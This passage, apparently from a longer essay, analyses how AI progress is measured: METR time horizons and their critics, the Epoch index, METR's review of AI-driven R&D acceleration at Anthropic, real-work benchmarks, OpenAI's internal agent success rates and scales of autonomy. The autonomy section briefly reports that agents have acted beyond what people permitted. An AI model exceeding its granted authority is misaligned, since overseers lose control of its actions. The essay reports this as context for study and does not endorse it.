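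The latest update, published on 20 November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year. If the interval were proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, an estimated horizon of 40 hours would have a range of 17 to 220 hours. Adding longer tasks should narrow the interval. When METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks in January, its upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

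Adding more long tasks creates another problem, because someone has to find out how long they take. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the tasks added in November as ones "estimated to take humans far longer" than the originals. To time people instead, METR would have to pay several experts to spend a week or more on the same task, and some of them would fail. Relying on estimates makes the scale least certain in the range where the leading models now score.

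### What the critics object to

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Mythos Preview had reached the top of METR's chart, and some observers said that the model had broken it. Marcus replied that plenty of room was left at 80% or 95%. He was right on this point, since Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, far below the length at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

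METR replies that a 99% horizon would be very hard to measure. The tasks would have to be very short (71 seconds in the example above), and there would have to be many more of them. Faulty tasks would also matter much more, because even a perfect model scores only 99% if one task in a hundred is impossible. METR adds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and expects the same of higher success rates. This is plausible over several years, but it holds only if the slope of the curve stays about the same, and the slope apparently changed for Opus 4.5.

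A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore won't help with many of the tasks it fails.

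Other critics doubt METR's measurements of how long the tasks take people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR says that most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities and that they average about five years of relevant experience. They are not typical workers, but they also know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR thinks they probably take longer than a professional doing similar work in a familiar job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

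In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the horizons to estimate how much better human data would change them. METR treats the average time for each task as exact, even if only a few people attempted it, and leaves out those who failed. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times alone indicate. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

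The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected because, if every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon becomes 2.3 times longer and the doubling time stays the same. Only errors whose relative size varies with task length could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler mentions one such error that the published data cannot rule out. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the measured times for the hardest tasks would be too short and the horizons of the best models would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

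*How to game the METR plot* makes the more radical criticism that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the method. On this view, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. METR also adds mainly models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to improve at this type of task. The criticism is partly right, because when a collection has few long tasks, one extra success can lengthen the horizon by a large factor. But the curve does not determine when that success will come. If developers had needed three years to get from one-hour to four-hour tasks, the same method would have shown a much slower trend.

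The curve rests on a testable assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relation is close to what METR assumes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

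This weakens the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. METR's revised horizon for GPT-4o, released in May of that year, is about 5 minutes, and Lee estimates about 40 minutes for o1, released in December. The leading models therefore crossed most of the easy stretch in the same year from which METR calculates its fastest doubling time. The objection is weaker for later models, whose horizons are all above 30 minutes.

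Critics also question whether an exponential is the right curve for the growth in horizons over time. METR found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually rises faster than an exponential. METR also rejects a curve that eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But it acknowledges that the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, and that small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The horizons measured so far therefore cannot show whether or when growth will level off.

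METR accepts the criticism that its tasks cover little besides software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Claims such as "AI can do a week's work" should therefore be limited to tasks like those METR tested.

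### One line through many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be calculated without measuring how long tasks take people. Epoch AI introduced it with nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses the logistic formula from the first section, in which a score depends on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Each model has the same capability value for every benchmark, whatever the subject, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A computer estimates all these values together, because a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The computer adjusts the values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

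The advantage of a single scale is that it can be used to compare models that never took the same test. As a simplified example, suppose there is an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a hard one whose difficulty is unknown, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 per point. Model A scores 82% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. The first score puts A's capability at 135, and the second then puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 150. Model B takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%, which puts its capability at 140. Model C takes only the hard one and scores 50%, which puts its capability at 150. C is therefore 10 points ahead of B, and the two can be compared because A took both benchmarks.

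The formula also predicts that B would score about 27% on the hard benchmark and C about 95% on the easy one. If their actual scores were very different from these predictions, one number would not be enough to describe each model.

The slope indicates how long a benchmark will remain useful. According to Epoch AI, scores on a benchmark with a steep curve soon reach the maximum, because a small gain in capability raises them a lot, while a benchmark with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range. As scores on old benchmarks reach the maximum, Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to the scale, provided that some models have been tested on both old and new ones.

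The scale's zero and the size of a point are set by convention. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would stretching the scale and reducing the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the values of two models. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch AI estimates progress on the ECI at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, found 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, which is close to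 METR's reported figure for November. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation because the rule was derived from models METR had already measured.

### Why scores rise together

A single index of general capability works only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. If half the models were good at mathematics but bad at programming, and the other half the reverse, a single capability score could not predict how well they did in each. In practice, scores in different fields correlate strongly enough for one number to predict much of a model's performance.

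In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern among schoolchildren. Those who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain it, and psychologists still disagree about whether this factor is a real ability or only a summary of many correlated ones.

For AI, one explanation is that models do share an underlying ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the progress METR saw to better logical reasoning and tool use, and to greater reliability and awareness of mistakes. These would help in almost any subject. For instance, a model that detects errors in a calculation may also detect them in a program.

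The other explanation is that developers improve their models in every field at once. A company preparing a new model can add mathematics problems, programming exercises and science questions to its training, because customers and reviewers will check all three. The scores then rise together even without a common ability behind them, just as a school's results in French and music might both improve if it hired better teachers for both in the same year.

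The correlation between scores on different tests across several years of models can't establish whether a single ability produces them, because any two things that grow over time will correlate, as a child's height and vocabulary do. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative, and such comparisons show at least one further dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models differ from the others. Training a model in one subject and testing it in another would be better still.

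Tests on material that developers have not trained for provide some mixed evidence of this kind. The improvement on Epoch AI's secret puzzle game supports the idea of a shared ability, while Opus 5's uneven results on the private Witness puzzles suggest that some gains depend on practice with similar material. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

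The answer hardly matters for ranking models on familiar kinds of benchmark, but it matters a great deal for predicting how they will do on other tasks. If there is a strong common ability, a model that gains 15 points should also improve at work that no developer has trained it for. It may not if developers have raised each score separately. Newsroom America reports that training by trial and error has brought gains mainly in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and that models did worse on the judgement tasks METR added in November. Low scores on such tasks don't show which explanation is right, since the tasks may simply be harder. A better test is whether scores on them rise as the index does.

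People fit the scale even less well than models do. In March 2026, untrained members of the public could finish ARC-AGI-3 games on which the best models scored below 1%, while the same models could solve mathematics problems far beyond most of those people. Any single capability score for a typical person would make the formula badly mispredict their results on either the games or the mathematics. The index is therefore much better for comparing models than for locating "human level".

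### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was more cautious, with a range of 1.3 to 3 according to Infobae's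 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's figure was higher than the estimate of 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. TheZvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

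The choice of method mattered even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The lower end would mean almost no acceleration. The 95% interval doesn't extend that low because such an interval normally covers the noise within one method, not the choice between methods.

A claim that progress has doubled in speed also needs an interval scale, with steps of equal size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, on the grounds that modelling assumptions determine the size of its steps. Stretching or compressing the upper part of AECI would change how much acceleration it shows.

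The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Naam suggests this is because Anthropic had been behind the leading developers and gained much of its speed by catching up. The lower figure is thus a better guide to the field as a whole. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, against Epoch AI's 14, would be an acceleration of only about 17%, though the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index.

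Slower growth in the earlier period also raises the ratio, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If they had gained 13 points a year in the earlier period, the ratio would be about 1.5 with the same recent gains.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The index cannot separate these causes, because it measures only how good the finished models are. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little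 weight, because employees had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought publishing the details would have increased the risks METR worries about. His reason may be sound, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR's own access was also limited, as Lorica points out, and much of the redacted evidence it did see had more than one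 plausible interpretation.

METR also cautioned that AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Such tasks are the easiest to train on, since software can reward each correct answer without a person reading it. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast on the index but much more slowly at work that only an expert can judge.

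## Whether test scores predict real work

Researchers have tested models on more realistic tasks to find out how far benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have also published how often their agents succeed at tasks their own employees give them.

### What a designed task leaves out

Witkin quotes METR's list of some differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. It rarely has to use a scarce resource sparingly, and few of its mistakes have lasting consequences. Lee adds that tasks in real workplaces often depend on other tasks, that goals change while people are working, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

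A model can pass a benchmark without being able to settle the questions an employee would face in the same task, because the benchmark's designer has already settled most of them. If the task is to make an online shop load faster, the designer supplies a copy of the site, a target such as two seconds, and a program that measures the loading time. An employee may first have to find out which pages customers complain about. The quickest fix might remove a feature that the sales team needs or require servers the company doesn't want to pay for, and a faulty change could take the shop offline for an afternoon.

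These simplifications usually make a task easier, but not always. Someone at work can ask what a request means or show a colleague a draft, and most benchmarks don't allow either.

### Professional tasks and paid projects

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test models on the documents that professionals produce, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and completed them. Other experts in the same occupation compare the human's work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and rate one as better or call a tie.

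Blind comparison lets a test include work that has no answer key, but the scores then depend on the graders' taste. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

At the launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. These figures include ties, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%.

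GDPval still gives the model a full description of the task, all the necessary files and a single attempt. OpenAI also tried shorter prompts that left the model to work out more of the context, and GPT-5 did worse with them.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, is closer to a real job. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at launch, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

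GPT-5 was tested on both in the same autumn. It equalled or beat the expert in about two in five GDPval comparisons but completed fewer than 2% of the freelance projects acceptably, so a good result on one realistic test guarantees little about another. The projects' length is one likely reason for the gap. Another is that many of them call for 3D models, video or audio, and agents often delivered incomplete work or files that would not open. The freelance result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 would have failed at 98% of office work. Current agents are also much stronger than those tested at launch.

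### Tasks that require judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes research tasks whose answers software cannot simply check. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

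The first result is hard to reconcile with another in the same summary. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar may be lower than real usefulness, or the harsher first result may cover different designs. Either way, the best models seem to have progressed within a year from clearly inadequate work to work that experts consider borderline.

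The bar is also high, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living. A design that is no use to them might still be better than what most software engineers would produce. For philosophical arguments, the standard for a good rating has to come from human judgement, which may favour human raters.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed the new tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Every score requires an expert's time, so there will be fewer scores, and experts may become more demanding as the designs improve. Some judgements also take a long time to check, as when a laboratory needs a year to find out whether it chose a good research direction.

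### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give agents real work every day, and the company has begun to measure the results. The first figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which it published in September. An AI classifier examined the agents' sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. In November it published newer figures, with a revised method, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed on their own:

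| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The first, third and fifth rows below come from OpenAI's summary, and the other two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
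| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives agents' success rates for broader categories of work between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

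With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if no model improves. With equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks of the kind in the last row, the rate would be 52%. It would rise to about 66% if monitoring grew to three quarters of the total. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks did change, so both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the improvement. The change in mix could also have hidden some progress, since OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

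The agents can still be useful despite a low rate of unaided success. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. The trades were hypothetical, so these figures are rough, but they strongly suggest that the staff found the agents useful.

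The same employees complained, according to TechRadar, that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, and that agents still have trouble planning experiments and judging research. So when an agent succeeds at a task, a researcher may need only to check the work quickly, or may spend an afternoon fixing it.

### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses such figures to argue that METR's famous chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. His figure for Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, is about nine minutes.

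He compares these with the horizons that the same companies' models should have on METR's tasks, extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratios refer to the 16 and nine minutes, the extrapolated horizons are roughly nine and six hours. The AI Futures Project's original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100.

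The benchmark side of this comparison is partly a projection. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, and using that model's four hours instead of nine would reduce the gap with OpenAI from 33-fold to 15-fold. But it would also compare an older Anthropic model with newer ones from OpenAI.

More seriously, the two sides may be timing different people. METR's testers have no inside knowledge of the tasks, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. At that ratio, a task that takes an expert 16 minutes would take METR's testers 160 minutes.

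| How much faster insiders are than METR's testers | Remaining gap, OpenAI | Remaining gap, Google |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| 3 times | 11-fold | 14-fold |
| 10 times | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |

Naam replies, correctly, that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but if experts are ten times faster, their speed accounts for most of the gap. The correction applies only if the companies' estimates assume an insider's speed. OpenAI described its estimate in September only as the time a human would take, so it is unclear which row of the table applies.

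Success also means something different in the two datasets, because an employee's request, unlike a METR task, may be vague or impossible to fulfil. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this. The classifier can also get a task's length wrong. If it labels a hard task as short and the agent fails, the success rate for short tasks falls and the 80% horizon shrinks, even though the agent is no worse.

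The 80% horizon is therefore fragile, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. One can place OpenAI's two groups of tasks at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's type of curve through the two success rates.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
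| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon would have doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon would hardly have grown. Naam, who works at 80%, finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts and extrapolations predict. Someone who used the 50% horizon would probably have been less struck by the difference. The 80% figures also lie far outside the range of the two groups. If the March success rate for longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would fall from 13 minutes to less than six. (Naam had data on shorter tasks too, so his own figure should be steadier.)

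A large gap remains at a 50% success rate. The time horizon reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks, about 40 hours, is 18 times the 2.2-hour figure, before any correction for the speed of experts.

Another problem is that the companies report on themselves. They choose which sessions to count and how to judge them, and outsiders cannot examine the sessions. A company that sells agents would normally prefer high success rates, which makes these low ones easier to believe. But OpenAI also has reason to reassure the public that people remain in charge of its research, and it describes its picture as "still partial". Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable detail. Anthropic's own research index measures how much work Claude leads under supervision, not how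 often it succeeds at delegated tasks.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can finish every job of that length. His evidence is weaker on the size of the gap between benchmarks and real work, since differences in timing and scoring could explain most of it. Success on OpenAI's real tasks also rose substantially in the same months, so his evidence doesn't show that benchmark progress is an illusion.

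The gap matters more for the future if it is widening. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, so his forecast of much slower progress rests on the growth rate inside OpenAI. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, are too little to establish that rate.

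### More code and not much more software

Researchers can also measure what reaches users instead of performance on individual tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang did this for software, and MIT Sloan described their findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so the additional releases may have been of little interest to users.

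Releases can increase much less than code output even if the agents program well. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and the other 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing changes, talking to users and so on. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the total to about 77. The team can then publish 30% more releases, although its programmers produce code at almost three times the old rate. Other possible explanations include longer code for the same function and projects that people start with AI but never finish.

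OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. In September it reported that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments than before, but warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and delay the rest of the work. The company's computing power had also grown, which may explain some of the extra experiments.

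A better approach is to measure directly how much time AI saves on real work, which METR has tried. In a randomised trial with the tools of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial has become harder to repeat. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers holding back work because they expected AI to speed it up, which would remove the tasks AI helps with most from the trial. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time a task takes from start to finish no longer measures how much of their attention it took.

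Surveys avoid these difficulties but rely on people's impressions. METR's *Featured Research* reports a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is so large, and the 2025 trial is a good reason to share that doubt.

Faster production also creates more work to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. More corrections followed later in the month. A count of manuscripts on the day of release would have included those that OpenAI later withdrew or corrected.

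## Autonomy

OpenAI's internal figures count the tasks that agents finished without help. This is one common meaning of autonomy, but people also call an agent autonomous if it has permission to act, if nobody is watching it, or if it decides what to work on. In human careers these tend to go together. A nurse who has mastered a procedure usually gets permission to perform it, and her colleagues then stop supervising her. AI systems often have one kind of autonomy without the others, because a company can change an agent's permissions in a settings menu without changing the model.

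### Four meanings of autonomy

Unaided ability is the ability to finish a task without help. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy in roughly this way, as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. METR's time horizon measures unaided ability in a few fields, but not what people let agents do.

Authority is what people have permitted a system to do. A company might allow an agent to read its customer records but not to change them, or to spend up to $50 without asking.

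Unattended operation means that nobody directs, approves or corrects the system while it works. A system's permissions do not determine how closely people supervise it in practice. A programmer may watch everything that an agent with full permission does, and a user may approve each step an agent proposes without reading it. Agents have also acted beyond what people permitted, which raises questions of responsibility.

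Choice of goals means that the system decides what to work on. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy, because people normally supply the problem, the training data and the measure of success. Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes, had more freedom. It chose and ran experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, then revised the probability of each hypothesis, but its designers had chosen the field.

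Most goals an agent sets for itself are steps towards someone else's goal. If its owner asks for a faster website, the agent may decide to compress the images. If it instead decided to make the site easier for blind visitors to use, and worked on that, it would have chosen its own goal.

| Case | Unaided ability | Authority | Unattended operation | Choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One trivial task | Full | Yes | None |
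| Model that can do a week of work but needs approval for each step | High | Very little | No | None |
| The same model with a user who approves everything unread | High | Very little | In effect, yes | None |
| Adam | High, within yeast genetics | Experiments in its laboratory | Largely | Experiments, but not the field |

Autonomy involves more than operating unattended. By that measure alone, a thermostat that runs all winter without human input would be more autonomous than any coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports similar cases. It used the company's model Claude to score agents' actions for autonomy from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 and automatic meeting reminders 7.6. Retrieving patients' medical records for a user averaged only 3.2, although a mistake there would matter far more.

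A model that needs approval for every step can be of little benefit to its user, however capable it is. If a week's work takes 2,000 actions and each waits three minutes for a person's approval, the waiting alone adds up to 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks.

### Three scales and one coding agent

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy, which look alike because most have about five levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose framework Anthropic cites, describe an agent by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy levels follow those for self-driving cars, which rank how much of the driving the system performs. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 4 it needs no driver under certain conditions, such as within one mapped city, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere.

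Morris and colleagues, whose performance levels are described earlier, rank autonomy by the role the AI plays. Their scale starts at level 0, where people use no AI, and continues with tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead rank it by the role of the user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The consultant on the first scale is an AI that gives advice when a person asks for it, while on the second it is a person who gives advice while the agent leads.

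A hypothetical coding agent shows how the scales differ. A programmer asks it to replace an online shop's payment system, a job that would take her three days. The agent plans the change, writes the code, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. She runs the agent twice, on identical copies of the shop. The first time, she approves every action. The second time, she turns on automatic approval and checks only the result.

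| Scale | What it ranks | Approval of every action | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The system's performance of the task | High | High |
| Morris and colleagues | The system's role | Collaborator or expert (3 or 4) | Agent (5) |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Approver (4) | Observer (5) |

These placements are debatable. The agent does the same work in both runs, so its rating for task performance should not change. But the car levels also depend on whether the driver has to supervise, which would lower the first run to about level 2. Feng and colleagues' scale puts the same run one step from the top, because "approver" is the closest of its five roles. Someone who approved only the risky steps would also be an approver, although the agent would have far more freedom. The difference between the scales is even clearer for the thermostat, because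 its owner is only an observer while the device can do almost nothing.

All three scales describe one agent and one user. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* adds a separate axis for orchestration, which runs from a single agent to a system that takes jobs from a queue, hands them to many agents and calls a person only when something fails. The number of agents matters even if each has the same permissions. A programmer can watch one agent for a full eight-hour day, but with twenty she has 24 minutes for each.

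### Claude Code in use

Anthropic studied Claude Code, its coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026 to find out how much autonomy people give agents in practice. It measured how long each turn lasted, where a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. It also recorded how often people let Claude act without manual approval and how often they interrupted it.

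| Measure | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September) | Over 45 minutes (early January) |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

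The near-doubling in the first row applies to a tiny part of use. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Anthropic looks at the longest turns because they come from the most ambitious uses. These turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic infers that users' growing trust, harder projects and product improvements contributed as well as better models. This is plausible, but users don't all switch to a new model on the day it is released, and gradual switching would also smooth the curve.

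Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. In practice, however, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes, slightly less than in early January. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans. Letting agents run longer and checking whether the results were still good would provide better evidence.

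The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, although the models had presumably not got worse. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions changed as the number of users doubled by mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length therefore depends heavily on who uses the agent and for what.

The second row has a similar weakness because it compares users with different amounts of experience. People who had to correct the agent constantly may have given up before their 750th session. Those who remained would then trust it more than the average beginner, even if nobody's trust had grown. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from users learning that they can turn this off.

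Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, but only 67% of those on complex tasks. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Staff who checked the classifications found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so these shares are probably too high. The classifications may also miss some human involvement, because a customer might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

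### Why people intervene less

At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell by about 40% within four months. The agent may have become more competent, its users may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped paying attention, and the fall alone doesn't show which.

In the following illustration, the agent makes ten mistakes per session at first, two of which are serious, and the user corrects 54% of them.

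| Explanation | Mistakes | Interventions | Uncorrected mistakes | Serious uncorrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
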